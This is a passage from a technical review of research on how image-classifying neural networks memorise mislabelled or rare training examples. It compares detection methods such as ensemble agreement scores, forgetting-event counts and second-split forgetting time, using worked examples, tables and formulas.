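The failed test casts doubt on comparisons between depths, such as the claim that networks are more similar in early layers than in late ones. It matters less for the main result, which compares two groups at the same layer with the same measure. Kornblith and colleagues also confirmed with CKA that wider networks are more similar.

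Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures, including both of these, in a benchmark called *ReSi*. In one task they trained groups of five networks, each group with a different share of random labels. They compared the networks' last hidden layers and scored how well each measure ranked pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. A perfect score is 1, and with three groups of five, random ranking would give about 0.29.

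| Network and data | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BERT, sentences from film reviews | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| GraphSAGE, a network of linked Flickr images | 0.44 | 0.66 |

For photographs, both measures separate the groups well, which fits the original finding. But the photograph test used 0%, 50% and 75% random labels, not 100%. The weaker scores for text and graphs are hard to interpret because the task assumes that networks trained on equally random labels resemble each other. Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks resemble each other no more than they resemble generalising ones. A low score could therefore mean that the measure missed a real resemblance or that there was none. In the graph test, each network even had its own set of random labels.

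### Where a single network memorises

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels shuffled. They examined each layer of a single network instead of comparing networks. At every layer, the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how easily flat boundaries could separate these clouds, a quantity they call manifold capacity. They measured it twice for the images with shuffled labels, first grouping them by the labels used in training and then by their true classes.

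At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the mislabelled images were well separated by true class, and increasingly so in deeper layers. They were barely separable by their shuffled labels at any layer. The network classified many of them correctly, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels.

By the end of training, the last few layers separated the images by their shuffled labels, and their separation by true class had got worse. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped mislabelled images with others of their true class. This helps explain why Morcos and colleagues found no difference between the groups in early layers. The abrupt change between the early and last layers surprised Stephenson and colleagues, who had expected from that earlier work that memorisation would build up gradually with depth.

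They then checked whether the late layers were responsible. In a fully trained network, they reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the three layers after it unchanged. The resulting network was more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best network from early in training. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a related result without any change to the weights. Individual layers of networks trained on corrupted labels contained enough information to predict true labels much better than the networks' own outputs did.

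Stephenson and colleagues argue that memorisation is delayed because correctly labelled images of a class reinforce each other's weight updates, while the contributions of shuffled labels mostly cancel at first. This is similar to the informal argument about shared patterns. Updates to the early layers remained substantial until well after the network had memorised the labels, so those layers weren't simply receiving too weak a training signal.

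*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner layers of a network trained on true labels had low rank, meaning that they relied on a few independent directions. The rank was much higher with random labels. This may help explain why memorising networks can differ more from run to run, since networks that use only a few directions may be more likely to settle on the same ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

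Stephenson and colleagues' method locates memorisation within a single network, which a distance between networks can't do. But it needs groups of images, 50 per class in their experiments, so it can't show whether the network has memorised a particular image.

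## Tracking single examples across separately trained networks

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained several networks and recorded after each epoch which of them classified each image correctly. They found that networks learn real images in nearly the same order. At any given epoch, either almost all the networks classify a particular image correctly or almost none do.

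### A shared learning order

In their largest experiment they trained 27 networks of the ResNet-50 design on ImageNet, each from its own random start and with its own data order. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they computed the share of the $N$ networks that were right at epoch $e$, which they call true-positive agreement (TPA):

$$\text{TPA}^e(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[f_i^e(x)=y]$$

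Before training, the networks predict at random, so the scores cluster around chance. Within a few epochs, most images score 0 and a small group score 1, with few in between. As training continues, images move from 0 to 1, and once most networks have learned an image, they rarely forget it.

For comparison, Hacohen and colleagues simulated networks of the same accuracy that each classified a random set of images correctly. The images' scores (the fraction of networks that classified each one correctly) clustered around the average accuracy. If 27 such networks were each 60% accurate, nearly all images would score between 0.3 and 0.9.

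The seeds are independent, so an image's TPA estimates the probability that one more run would classify it correctly at that epoch. A score near 0 or 1 means that the result depends almost entirely on the image, while a score in the middle means that the networks disagree and the result depends on the seed.

Averaging an image's TPA over epochs shows how early the networks learn it, because images they learn early score high for longer. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others.

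The order in which networks learn examples doesn't depend on the exact training images either. Hacohen and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained a group of networks on each part. All the groups learned the same test images in a similar order. Since none of the networks had trained on those images, this order can't come from memorising them.

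Some of the early agreement reflects classes rather than individual images. On a dataset of five classes of small mammals, only images from two classes reached a TPA of 1 at first, because the networks began by using few of the labels. For example, if all the networks overuse the label "mouse", they will all classify images of mice correctly.

### Where the shared order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues also looked for datasets that networks learn in no common order. They found none among real datasets with their original labels, but constructed some. One had images of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, and another had inputs from two overlapping clouds of random points. In both, the TPA scores clustered around the average accuracy for much of training.

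In the most important control for memorisation, the researchers shuffled the labels of the 2,500 small-mammal images and trained 100 networks on them. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images and chance accuracy on the test images, so they had only memorised. This time the TPA scores on the training images formed a single cluster that moved upwards during training, because different networks were memorising the images in different orders. The researchers removed dropout here, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because with true labels the shared order appeared both with and without dropout.

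The order doesn't depend only on the images. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, also has a learning order, because it gets more accurate as it adds classifiers. On CIFAR-10, that order had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When AdaBoost used a trained network's features instead of raw pixels, the correlation fell to 0.05.

### A stricter measure and a conflicting result

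Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, repeated the comparison with a stricter measure. At each epoch, they divided the number of images that all five networks got right by the number that at least one got right. Five networks that are each 80% accurate could score zero if each missed a different fifth of the images. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the images. Actual agreement was higher than either figure, and it persisted across batch sizes and four network designs.

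They also found agreement when they trained on random labels, although it grew more slowly, and they note that this contradicts Hacohen and colleagues. The two groups used different images, networks and learning rates. They also set different standards for agreement. Suppose each network has a 60% chance of being right about half of the images and a 40% chance for the other half. All five are then right on 4.4% of the images, against 3.1% if every image had the same 50% chance. That is more agreement than chance would produce, but the seed still largely decides the outcome for every image. Some images may therefore be slightly easier to memorise than others, whatever their labels, even if the networks don't learn them in a clear shared order.

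Pliushch and colleagues then asked which images networks learn first. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, the networks started with large objects and uncluttered pictures. The average entropy of the images that all networks had learned, a measure of visual variety, had a correlation of 0.88 with agreement. On a collection of textures the relationship reversed, and the networks learned the more varied images first. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 showed weak trends in the same direction as the textures. No simple image property seems to explain the order, and the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both averages drift over the epochs and any two such trends tend to correlate.

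### Networks learn mislabelled examples at scattered times

The experiments above used either the original labels or entirely random ones. Detecting memorisation by disagreement requires a difference between examples within one training set, and *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* reports such a difference. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall gave some images in standard datasets wrong labels, then trained ensembles on them, typically of ten DenseNets. The networks learned most of the correctly labelled images first, and at about the same time as each other. They learned the mislabelled images later, and different networks learned the same mislabelled image at different times.

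To check this, they compared the TPA scores in each group with a binomial distribution, the distribution expected if every example in the group had the same chance of being right in every network. The scores of correctly labelled images were far from binomial throughout. Those of mislabelled images were much closer to binomial, so the point in training at which a network fits a particular wrong label depends largely on its seed.

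This is more direct evidence for the hypothesis than a comparison of whole networks, because the same networks trained on both kinds of example. It applies only during training, since every TPA score is 1 once the networks fit all the training examples. It also doesn't show whether networks learn rare, correctly labelled images together or at scattered times.

### The scores on three examples

Shwartz and colleagues average the TPA over all $E$ epochs and call the result the ensemble learning pace (ELP). It is the same average that Hacohen and colleagues used for the learning order:

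$$\text{ELP}(x,y)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\text{TPA}^e(x,y)$$

They record each prediction as the image passes through the network during training, so the score takes almost no computation beyond training the ensemble.

The table shows three invented examples with five networks and four epochs. Each epoch column shows how many networks predict the given label. The last column gives the share of network pairs in which exactly one network predicts that label, averaged over the epochs.

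| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Learning pace | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, correct label | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Rare, correct label | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Mislabelled | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 20% |

The rare and the mislabelled examples have the same learning pace, even though the networks never disagree about one and often disagree about the other. This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose network $i$ first gets an example right at epoch $t_i$ and never loses it again. It is then right in $E+1-t_i$ of the $E$ epochs, and averaging over networks gives

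$$\text{ELP}=\frac{E+1-\bar t}{E}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average learning time. The spread of the learning times has dropped out. Shwartz and colleagues describe the score as reflecting both when networks learn an example and how consistently they do so, but without forgetting it reflects only the average time.

They use a second score, the bimodality index, to measure agreement over the whole training set at one epoch. If $a$ is the share of examples that every network gets right and $b$ the share that every network gets wrong, then

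$$\text{BI}(e)=\sqrt a+\sqrt b$$

For the three examples in the table, the index is 0.82, 1.15, 0.82 and 1.00 in epochs 1 to 4. It dips at epoch 3, when the networks disagree on the mislabelled example.

In a real training set the index often rises, falls and then rises again. With ten networks and 20% wrong labels, the index is $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2}=1.34$ when the networks have learned all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. When each network has fitted a random half of the wrong labels, there are hardly any wrong labels that all ten still fail to predict, and the index is about 0.91. When the networks have fitted every label, it is 1. In the experiments, the index fell when test accuracy fell, as Shwartz and colleagues expected from the linear-regression theorem. When the networks didn't overfit, the index and test accuracy were no longer linked.

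However, the index can fall even when the networks agree. If all ten networks fitted each wrong label at the same epoch, the index would still fall from 1.34 to 1, because the two groups would become less equal in size. Only a value below 1 shows that the networks disagree on some examples.

### Setting the threshold with a mixture fit

To turn the learning pace into a detector, one needs a cut-off. Shwartz and colleagues obtain it without knowing how many labels are wrong, in a method they call DisagreeNet:

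1. Compute the learning pace of every training example and plot how common each value is. The plot usually has two humps.
2. Fit a mixture of two curves to the plot. A fitting program adjusts the position, width and size of each curve until their sum matches the data. The curves come from the beta family, which suits scores between 0 and 1.
3. Place the cut-off where the curves cross. An example with that score is equally likely to belong to either group.
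4. Flag every example below the cut-off as mislabelled. The flagged share of the training set is the estimate of the noise level.

Suppose 20% of the examples are mislabelled and follow a beta curve with parameters 4 and 6, whose mean is 0.4. The rest are correctly labelled and follow a beta curve with parameters 12 and 3, whose mean is 0.8. The curves, scaled to the size of their groups, cross at about 0.56. Since 85% of the mislabelled examples and 2% of the correctly labelled ones fall below that value, the estimated noise level is about 19% of all examples.

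The usual summary of such a result is the F1 score. It is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of precision (the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, here 91%) and recall (the share of mislabelled examples that the detector flags, here 85%). The F1 score here is 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

The method assumes that the lower hump consists of mislabelled examples, but the fit produces two curves for any training set, even one without errors. In a set without errors, the lower curve would describe whatever the networks learned last, which could include the rare examples that a good filter should keep.

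### How much a larger ensemble helps

If most of the useful information came from disagreement between networks, a single network should be a poor detector and a large ensemble a good one. Shwartz and colleagues measured F1 for ensembles of one to ten networks. The last column below, added here for comparison, gives the F1 score of a detector that flags every example.

| Data and noise | One network | Ten networks | Flagging everything |
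|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% symmetric | 0.605 | 0.936 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% asymmetric | 0.355 | 0.814 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 0.739 | 0.812 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% symmetric | 0.225 | 0.864 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric label noise, one network finds wrong labels as well as ten do. A single network makes only one prediction per example at a given epoch, so this result can't depend on disagreement between networks. The time at which the network learns each label is enough to find the errors.

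With 10% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the score more than doubles. This fits the finding that networks learn wrong labels at varying times. Each network happens to fit some wrong labels early, which makes them look correct, but which ones it fits early differs between networks. Averaging across networks therefore brings each example closer to its typical learning time. On this reading, the ensemble removes the error caused by this variation, and the detector still relies on wrong labels being learned late.

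The gain on CIFAR-100 with 10% symmetric noise probably has another cause. The score rises from 0.225 with one network to 0.855 with two and then hardly changes, although averaging over two networks reduces scatter only moderately. The single-network score is also close to what flagging every example would give, so the mixture fit may have put the cut-off in the wrong place.

In the last row, neither one network nor ten does much better than flagging everything. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, and with 40% asymmetric noise about 200 of them carry the same wrong label. A network can learn that many similar images with the same label as a pattern, so it may learn many of these wrong labels as early as the correct ones. Using more networks can't help when the average learning times for wrong and correct labels overlap.

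The detector still helped somewhat there. When Shwartz and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest, it reached 61.3% test accuracy. Removing the same share of images at random gave 44.6%, and training on only the correct labels gave 75%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the corresponding figures were 91.9%, 79.3% and 94.3%. The accuracies after filtering come from the best epoch of the retraining, so they are somewhat inflated.

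### Late learning or disagreement

Shwartz and colleagues argue that agreement between networks adds information beyond learning time. They compared the learning pace with the loss and the margin, each averaged over the same networks and epochs. The margin is the gap between the network's output for the given label and its highest output for any other class. All three scores worked well for symmetric noise, but the learning pace worked much better than the other two for asymmetric noise. Since all three used the whole ensemble, the advantage must come from counting right and wrong answers instead of measuring confidence. Shwartz and colleagues attribute it to networks giving some probability to a wrong label well before they predict it, which blurs the loss and the margin but not the count.

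They also compared correctly labelled and mislabelled examples that one network in the ensemble had learned at about the same time. Across the other networks, TPA rose more slowly for the mislabelled examples. With asymmetric noise, this difference was larger than the difference in the average probability of the given label. They think the slower rise is probably why the learning pace works better.

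But choosing examples by their learning time in one network doesn't make their average learning times equal. If one network learned a mislabelled example early, that was probably an exception, and the other networks will tend to learn it later. TPA would then rise more slowly simply because most networks learn the example late. Isolating disagreement would require matching the two groups on their average learning time over many networks, then comparing how widely the times vary.

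Even then, late fitting and widely spread fitting times may have a common cause. In the model where features differ between runs, labels that take longer to fit also have more scattered fitting times. If so, networks would still disagree more about wrong labels, but their disagreement might add little information beyond the average learning time.

### Errors made by real annotators

On real data the detector seems to miss many label errors. Researchers presume that about 38% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes, but Shwartz and colleagues estimated 17%. Removing the flagged pictures raised test accuracy from 69% to 70.8%. On Animal-10N, a set of easily confused pairs of animals, they estimated 7.8% against a presumed 8%. These figures match closely, but they only count errors, so they don't show whether the detector flagged the right pictures.

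They observed hardly any overfitting on Clothing1M, which suggests that the estimate is low because real errors often follow patterns. If annotators regularly label a certain kind of jacket "coat", a network can learn that habit as easily as a correct rule, and it would predict "coat" for such a jacket even if that picture had been left out of training. The picture is then mislabelled but not memorised, so a detector that relies on memorisation should miss it, however many networks it uses.

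### Agreement on unseen inputs

Stern and colleagues applied the same idea to test images, to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They trained five networks on data with planted errors and looked at the test images that the networks misclassified in the last epoch. In many settings, most wrong answers were ones that only one or two of the five networks gave. On harder data such as CIFAR-100, a majority of the networks agreed on more of the wrong answers.

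This differs from what Hacohen and colleagues found on ImageNet, where networks mostly gave the same answer even when it was wrong. Hacohen and colleagues had added no wrong labels, but the networks in the newer experiments had memorised some, and these may have affected each network's predictions for nearby unseen images differently.

Stern and colleagues then included the predictions from earlier epochs. They computed each class's share of all predictions across networks and epochs. This is the learning pace formula with that class in place of the given label.

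For example, five networks that each classify a photograph of a dog at four epochs give 20 predictions. If three networks predict "cat" and two predict "dog" in the last epoch, the final answer by majority vote is "cat". But if 13 of the 20 predictions are "dog" and 5 are "cat", "cat" has 8 fewer predictions than "dog", so the final answer has a margin of −8/20, or −0.4. In the experiments, most final answers with a negative margin were wrong, and the vast majority of correct answers had a positive margin. Correct predictions varied less across networks and epochs than wrong ones.

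Their method, max agreement prediction (MAP), chooses the class with the highest share. The table compares its test accuracy with the last-epoch accuracy of a single network and of a majority vote.

| Training data | Single network | Majority vote of five | MAP with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 67.7% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 47.5% | 53.4% | 57.5% |
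| Clothing1M | 65.1% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| Animal-10N | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

The first row lets us separate the two sources of variation. Voting across networks adds about 11 percentage points, and including earlier epochs adds about another 11. More networks can't replace the earlier epochs, since the majority vote reached only 84.2% even with as many networks as were useful. Many of the earlier predictions come from before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, so much of the benefit may come from the order of learning rather than disagreement between seeds. The method needs several saved copies of each network, but a few spread evenly over training worked nearly as well as one from every epoch.

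A wrong prediction on a test image may be a side effect of a memorised label, but the agreement score doesn't identify which training example caused it. For a training image, one could compare the most frequent prediction with the given label, which is a different measure from disagreement between networks. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" would stand out if most predictions over the whole run were "dog".

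## Tracking single examples through one training run: forgetting events

A training run produces a prediction for every example in every epoch, so one can look for unstable predictions without training an ensemble. Toneva and colleagues did this by counting forgetting events. They hypothesised that an example which a network keeps forgetting has little in common with the rest of its training set. If so, the count could be a sign of memorisation that takes little computation to obtain.

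### Counting forgetting events

Let $a_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly after $t$ weight updates, and 0 if it doesn't. A forgetting event occurs when $a_i^t=1$ and $a_i^{t+1}=0$, and a learning event when the change goes the other way. An exact count needs a prediction for every example after every update. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, that would be almost 20 million predictions per epoch. Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it appears in a batch, because training computes its prediction then anyway:

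1. Set every example's count and its last recorded result to 0.
2. Draw a batch and record, for each example in it, whether the network's prediction matches the label (1) or not (0).
3. If an example's last result was 1 and the new one is 0, add one to its count.
4. Store the new results, update the weights and draw the next batch.

The count is a lower bound. If the network gets an example right at one check and wrong at the next, it must have forgotten the example at least once in between. But it can also forget an example and relearn it between two checks, which the count does not include.

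The table applies the procedure to four invented examples, each with eight checks.

| Results at the eight checks | Forgetting events | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 8 |

The examples in the first and third rows are unforgettable, because the network learns them and never gets them wrong afterwards. The example in the last row also has a count of zero, but only because the network never learned it. Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

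The count of forgetting events depends on the label, so it misses some disagreement between epochs. If the network's predictions for a photograph labelled "dog" change from "cat" to "truck" and back, all of them are wrong, so no forgetting event occurs.

### Most forgotten images are not memorised

Toneva and colleagues trained networks from five seeds on each of three datasets and counted the images that were unforgettable in all five runs. These made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of permuted MNIST, and 31.3% of CIFAR-10. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of every digit in the same way, which breaks up the strokes. On CIFAR-100, only 7.6% of the images were unforgettable.

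The CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 3.99%, which limits how many of the forgotten images it can have memorised. The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, which is about 0.04 if the network fits its training set. If no score is negative, at most 8% of the images can score 0.5 or more, because 8% × 0.5 = 0.04. Only 31.3% of the images were unforgettable in all five runs, and the other 68.7% had unstable results in at least one. Therefore, at least 60% of the training set had unstable results in some run but scored below the 0.5 cut-off for memorisation.

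Random changes to the training images may cause some of this instability. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with data augmentation, which randomly alters each image, and cutout, which blanks out a random square. If the square covers the dog's head on one presentation, the procedure may count a forgetting event for an image that the network would still classify correctly without the square.

Unforgettable images, on the other hand, seem to get support from other images. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two groups in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. The network lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones, but lost much more on the forgettable images in the reverse case. This suggests that most unforgettable images are generalised examples, although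 the experiment isn't the same as leaving images out, because the network had already trained on both groups.

### Removing the least-forgotten and the most-forgotten images

If a network can learn enough from other images to classify the unforgettable ones, it should not need many of the unforgettable ones for training. Toneva and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images, starting with those forgotten least often, and retrained from scratch each time. They could remove 30% of the images with no clear loss of test accuracy, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. On MNIST, they could remove up to 80%.

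They also removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking. For most of the ranking, accuracy fell more when the removed images had more forgetting events. The drop became smaller again for the most-forgotten images, and they suggest that some of these are outliers or mislabelled and harm the network. The count alone doesn't separate the harmful images from useful ones with similar counts.

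*Trust the Unreliability* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose a small training set, mainly for medical images. Keeping only the most-forgotten images worked badly when the set was very small. A network trained on the most-forgotten tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 52.3% test accuracy, against 71.6% for a random tenth. On a set of abdominal organ scans, the result was 33.2% against 81.0%. When half of the scans were kept, the most-forgotten ones did slightly better than a random half, at 91.2% against 89.6%. A network evidently needs enough typical examples to learn the common patterns before the forgotten ones help much.

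Liang and colleagues combine the forgetting count with a measure of how much the network's confidence fluctuates. The combined score reached 79.6% with a tenth of CIFAR-10. They assume that often-forgotten images lie near a decision boundary. An image can lie there because it is ambiguous, whether or not the network has memorised its label.

### Instability as a repeatable property

A count from one run is useful only if another run would give a similar count. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.892 between the CIFAR-10 counts from pairs of runs, across ten seeds. When they added up the counts within two groups of five runs, the correlation between the totals was 0.976.

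These two figures fit a simple model in which each image has a fixed tendency to be forgotten and each run adds its own random variation. If single runs correlate at $r$, totals over $k$ runs should then correlate at

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.892$ and $k=5$, the formula gives 0.976, which matches the measured value. So instability within a run can be a repeatable property of an example, even though each run starts from random weights and uses a random data order.

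Toneva and colleagues also estimated how many forgetting events would occur by chance. They copied a network before training and updated the copy with the same gradients in shuffled order, so the updates had a realistic size but no useful direction. The copy forgot each image at most twice, and usually less than once on average over five seeds. This control may understate chance forgetting, because a network that learns nothing classifies few images correctly, and only those images can be forgotten.

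Forgetting counts are much less repeatable in fine-tuning, where a network already trained on one dataset continues training on another. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two kinds of network on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. With ten seeds and the same training images each time, the rank correlation of forgetting counts between runs was only 0.37 to 0.56. By the formula above, reaching a correlation of 0.9 would require adding up the counts from roughly 7 to 15 runs, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

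The values may be low because the networks forgot so few images. Between 55% and 77% of the images had no forgetting events after the network first learned them, so much of the ranking consists of ties. An earlier version of the paper reported that forgetting wasn't repeatable at all, but it had matched images by their position in the training list. Each seed produced a different list, so the earlier version had compared different images.

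Daga and Ramu also found that forgetting is usually brief. Among images forgotten at least once, the network had a 2% to 5% chance per epoch of misclassifying an image it had been getting right, and a 47% to 70% chance per epoch of getting a forgotten image right again. Fewer than 1% of all images were never classified correctly again after the network first forgot them.

These rates help explain how runs that disagree can have similar counts. Suppose a network loses an image with probability 3% and regains it with probability 60% in each epoch. In the long run it is right in 0.60/(0.60 + 0.03), or 95%, of epochs and has about 2.9 forgetting events per 100 epochs. Two separate runs have the same expected count, but their lapses fall in different epochs, so exactly one of them is right about 9% of the time. In this example, the same lapses cause both the instability within a run and the disagreement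 between runs.

If every run learns an example late and then keeps it, but the runs learn it at different times, they disagree about it for a while even though each run has zero forgetting events.

Which images a network forgets also depends on the type of network. On a related measure of how easily a network forgets each image, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs of the same design, but only 0.19 to 0.30 between a convolutional network and a transformer. Toneva and colleagues had found better transfer between designs when training from scratch. Many of the images that were unforgettable for a deep network could be identified by training a much smaller convolutional one. A third, wider network kept nearly its full accuracy when trained without the 30% of images that the deep network had forgotten least.

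Daga and Ramu trained more often on easily forgotten images, but none of their sampling schedules clearly beat uniform sampling. With three seeds per schedule, they couldn't detect differences smaller than about four percentage points. Extra training on a forgotten image may do little because networks usually relearn it within an epoch or two anyway.

### Wrong labels, noisy pictures and duplicates

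Toneva and colleagues planted errors by giving random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, and these errors topped their forgetting ranking. None of the images with changed labels was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels, so the increase came from the changed labels.

When Toneva and colleagues kept the labels but added strong random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting counts resembled the one for changed labels. A high count can therefore come from a correctly labelled picture that the network can hardly recognise, as well as from a label error.

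Each of the 36 most-forgotten images in CIFAR-100 appears in the training set under more than one label. One picture is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "mouse" and "shrew". The network can't be right about both copies at once, and its prediction keeps changing as training on each copy pushes it towards that copy's label.

These duplicates would probably have memorisation scores near 0.5. A network trained on both copies would match a given copy's label about half the time. A network trained without that copy would learn the other label and almost never match the missing one. The most unstable images would then be only partly memorised, whereas a firmly fitted wrong label scores close to 1.

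### Wrong labels with few forgetting events

Other experiments contradict the finding that networks forget mislabelled examples most. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, changed 10% of the labels in several datasets and measured how well different scores identify the mislabelled examples. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5. The forgetting count scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.38 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. On the last two, mislabelled examples typically had fewer forgetting events than correctly labelled ones.

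Maini and colleagues suggest that networks often learn wrong labels so late that there is little time left to forget them, as in the third row of the table above. The length of training may explain why their results differ from those of Toneva and colleagues, who trained for 200 epochs and kept the learning rate at its highest value for the first 60. Maini and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs and stopped after five epochs of perfect training accuracy. More epochs with large updates give a network more chances to fit a wrong label and then forget it. Neither group tested this explanation for wrong labels by varying the length of training, though Toneva and colleagues found that their ranking of ordinary CIFAR-10 images was very stable after 75 epochs.

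The count is least informative at the start of training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, point out that easy images with wrong labels can have no forgetting events in this phase. For example, if a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the network soon predicts "dog" and keeps doing so, and it can't forget the label "cat" before it has learned it. The same photograph with the correct label would also have a count of zero, because the network learns that label quickly and doesn't forget it.

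### Counting wrong answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose to count wrong events instead, meaning the epochs in which the prediction differs from the given label. For an example $x_i$ with label $\bar y_i$, trained for $T$ epochs, the count is

$$w_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[f_t(x_i)\neq\bar y_i]$$

The clear dog labelled "cat" gains a wrong event in nearly every early epoch, while the correctly labelled one gains hardly any. This count never falls. If the network fits the label "cat" at epoch 40, the image's loss drops to nearly zero, but its count still includes the wrong events from the first 39 epochs. We can therefore still find the mislabelled image after the network fits all the training labels, if the earlier predictions were recorded.

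In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, used one of the two counts to separate clean labels from wrong ones, and continued training with that information. When they separated the labels after two epochs, the final network reached 83.6% test accuracy with wrong events and 67.0% with forgetting events. When they did so after eight epochs, it reached 81.5% and 81.7%. The forgetting count became useful once the network had begun to fit the wrong labels.

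For a single network, the learning pace of Shwartz and colleagues is $1-w_i/T$, so the wrong-event count $w_i$ ranks examples in the reverse order and adds no new information. Like learning pace, it cannot separate a mislabelled example from a rare one that the network learns equally late. It also measures mismatch with the label rather than instability, since the early predictions for the clear dog labelled "cat" are stable but still count as wrong.

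### Forgetting after a switch to new data

Maini and colleagues wanted a score that separates mislabelled examples from rare ones. They split the training data at random into two halves and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the first half until it predicts all the labels there correctly, including the wrong ones.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. For each example in the first half, record the epoch of this second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again. This is its second-split forgetting time.

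Suppose the first half contains a dog labelled "cat". Training on the many correctly labelled dogs in the second half quickly changes the network's answer back to "dog". A rare example, such as the only photograph of an unusual breed, has no closely similar images in the second half. Little there directly contradicts its label, so the network should forget it slowly. A difficult image of a common kind has similar images there, which help the network remember it.

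Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more weights than examples. They assume that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples and that the groups of examples don't overlap. If training on the second half continues forever, the model approaches a solution that depends only on the second half. In that limit, it has forgotten both the mislabelled and the rare examples from the first half, but it still gets the difficult ones right. At a suitable earlier time, it has forgotten the mislabelled examples but not yet the rare ones.

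In the limit, the model loses all trace of the first half of the data and predicts as if it had never trained on it. This resembles the second term of the memorisation score, except that half the data is left out instead of one example. By this standard, the model had memorised both the rare and the mislabelled examples. The speed at which it forgets them helps distinguish the two kinds.

Second-split forgetting time found wrong labels much better than the number of forgetting events did, with an AUC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.99 on MNIST. It was also fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between seeds, compared with 0.52 for the time when the network learned each example in the first stage.

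The evidence on rare examples is thinner. Maini and colleagues built a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Networks learned images from small subgroups later, but second-split forgetting time hardly depended on subgroup size, so a filter based on it wouldn't remove small subgroups first. But after the random split, even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half, so the network still saw similar images when it trained on the second half. The test therefore doesn't cover an example that is the only one of its kind. Maini and colleagues did include such examples in artificial data, and the network forgot them slowly, as their theory predicts.

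Fast forgetting doesn't always indicate a wrong label either. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones. The labels were correct, but the network seems to have relied on the background, so these images were exceptions to the pattern it had learned. Filtering them out would strengthen its reliance on background colour.

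The method also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If it is very low, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting anything from the first. If it is very high, training may become unstable and the network may forget everything.

### Forgetting images outside the training set

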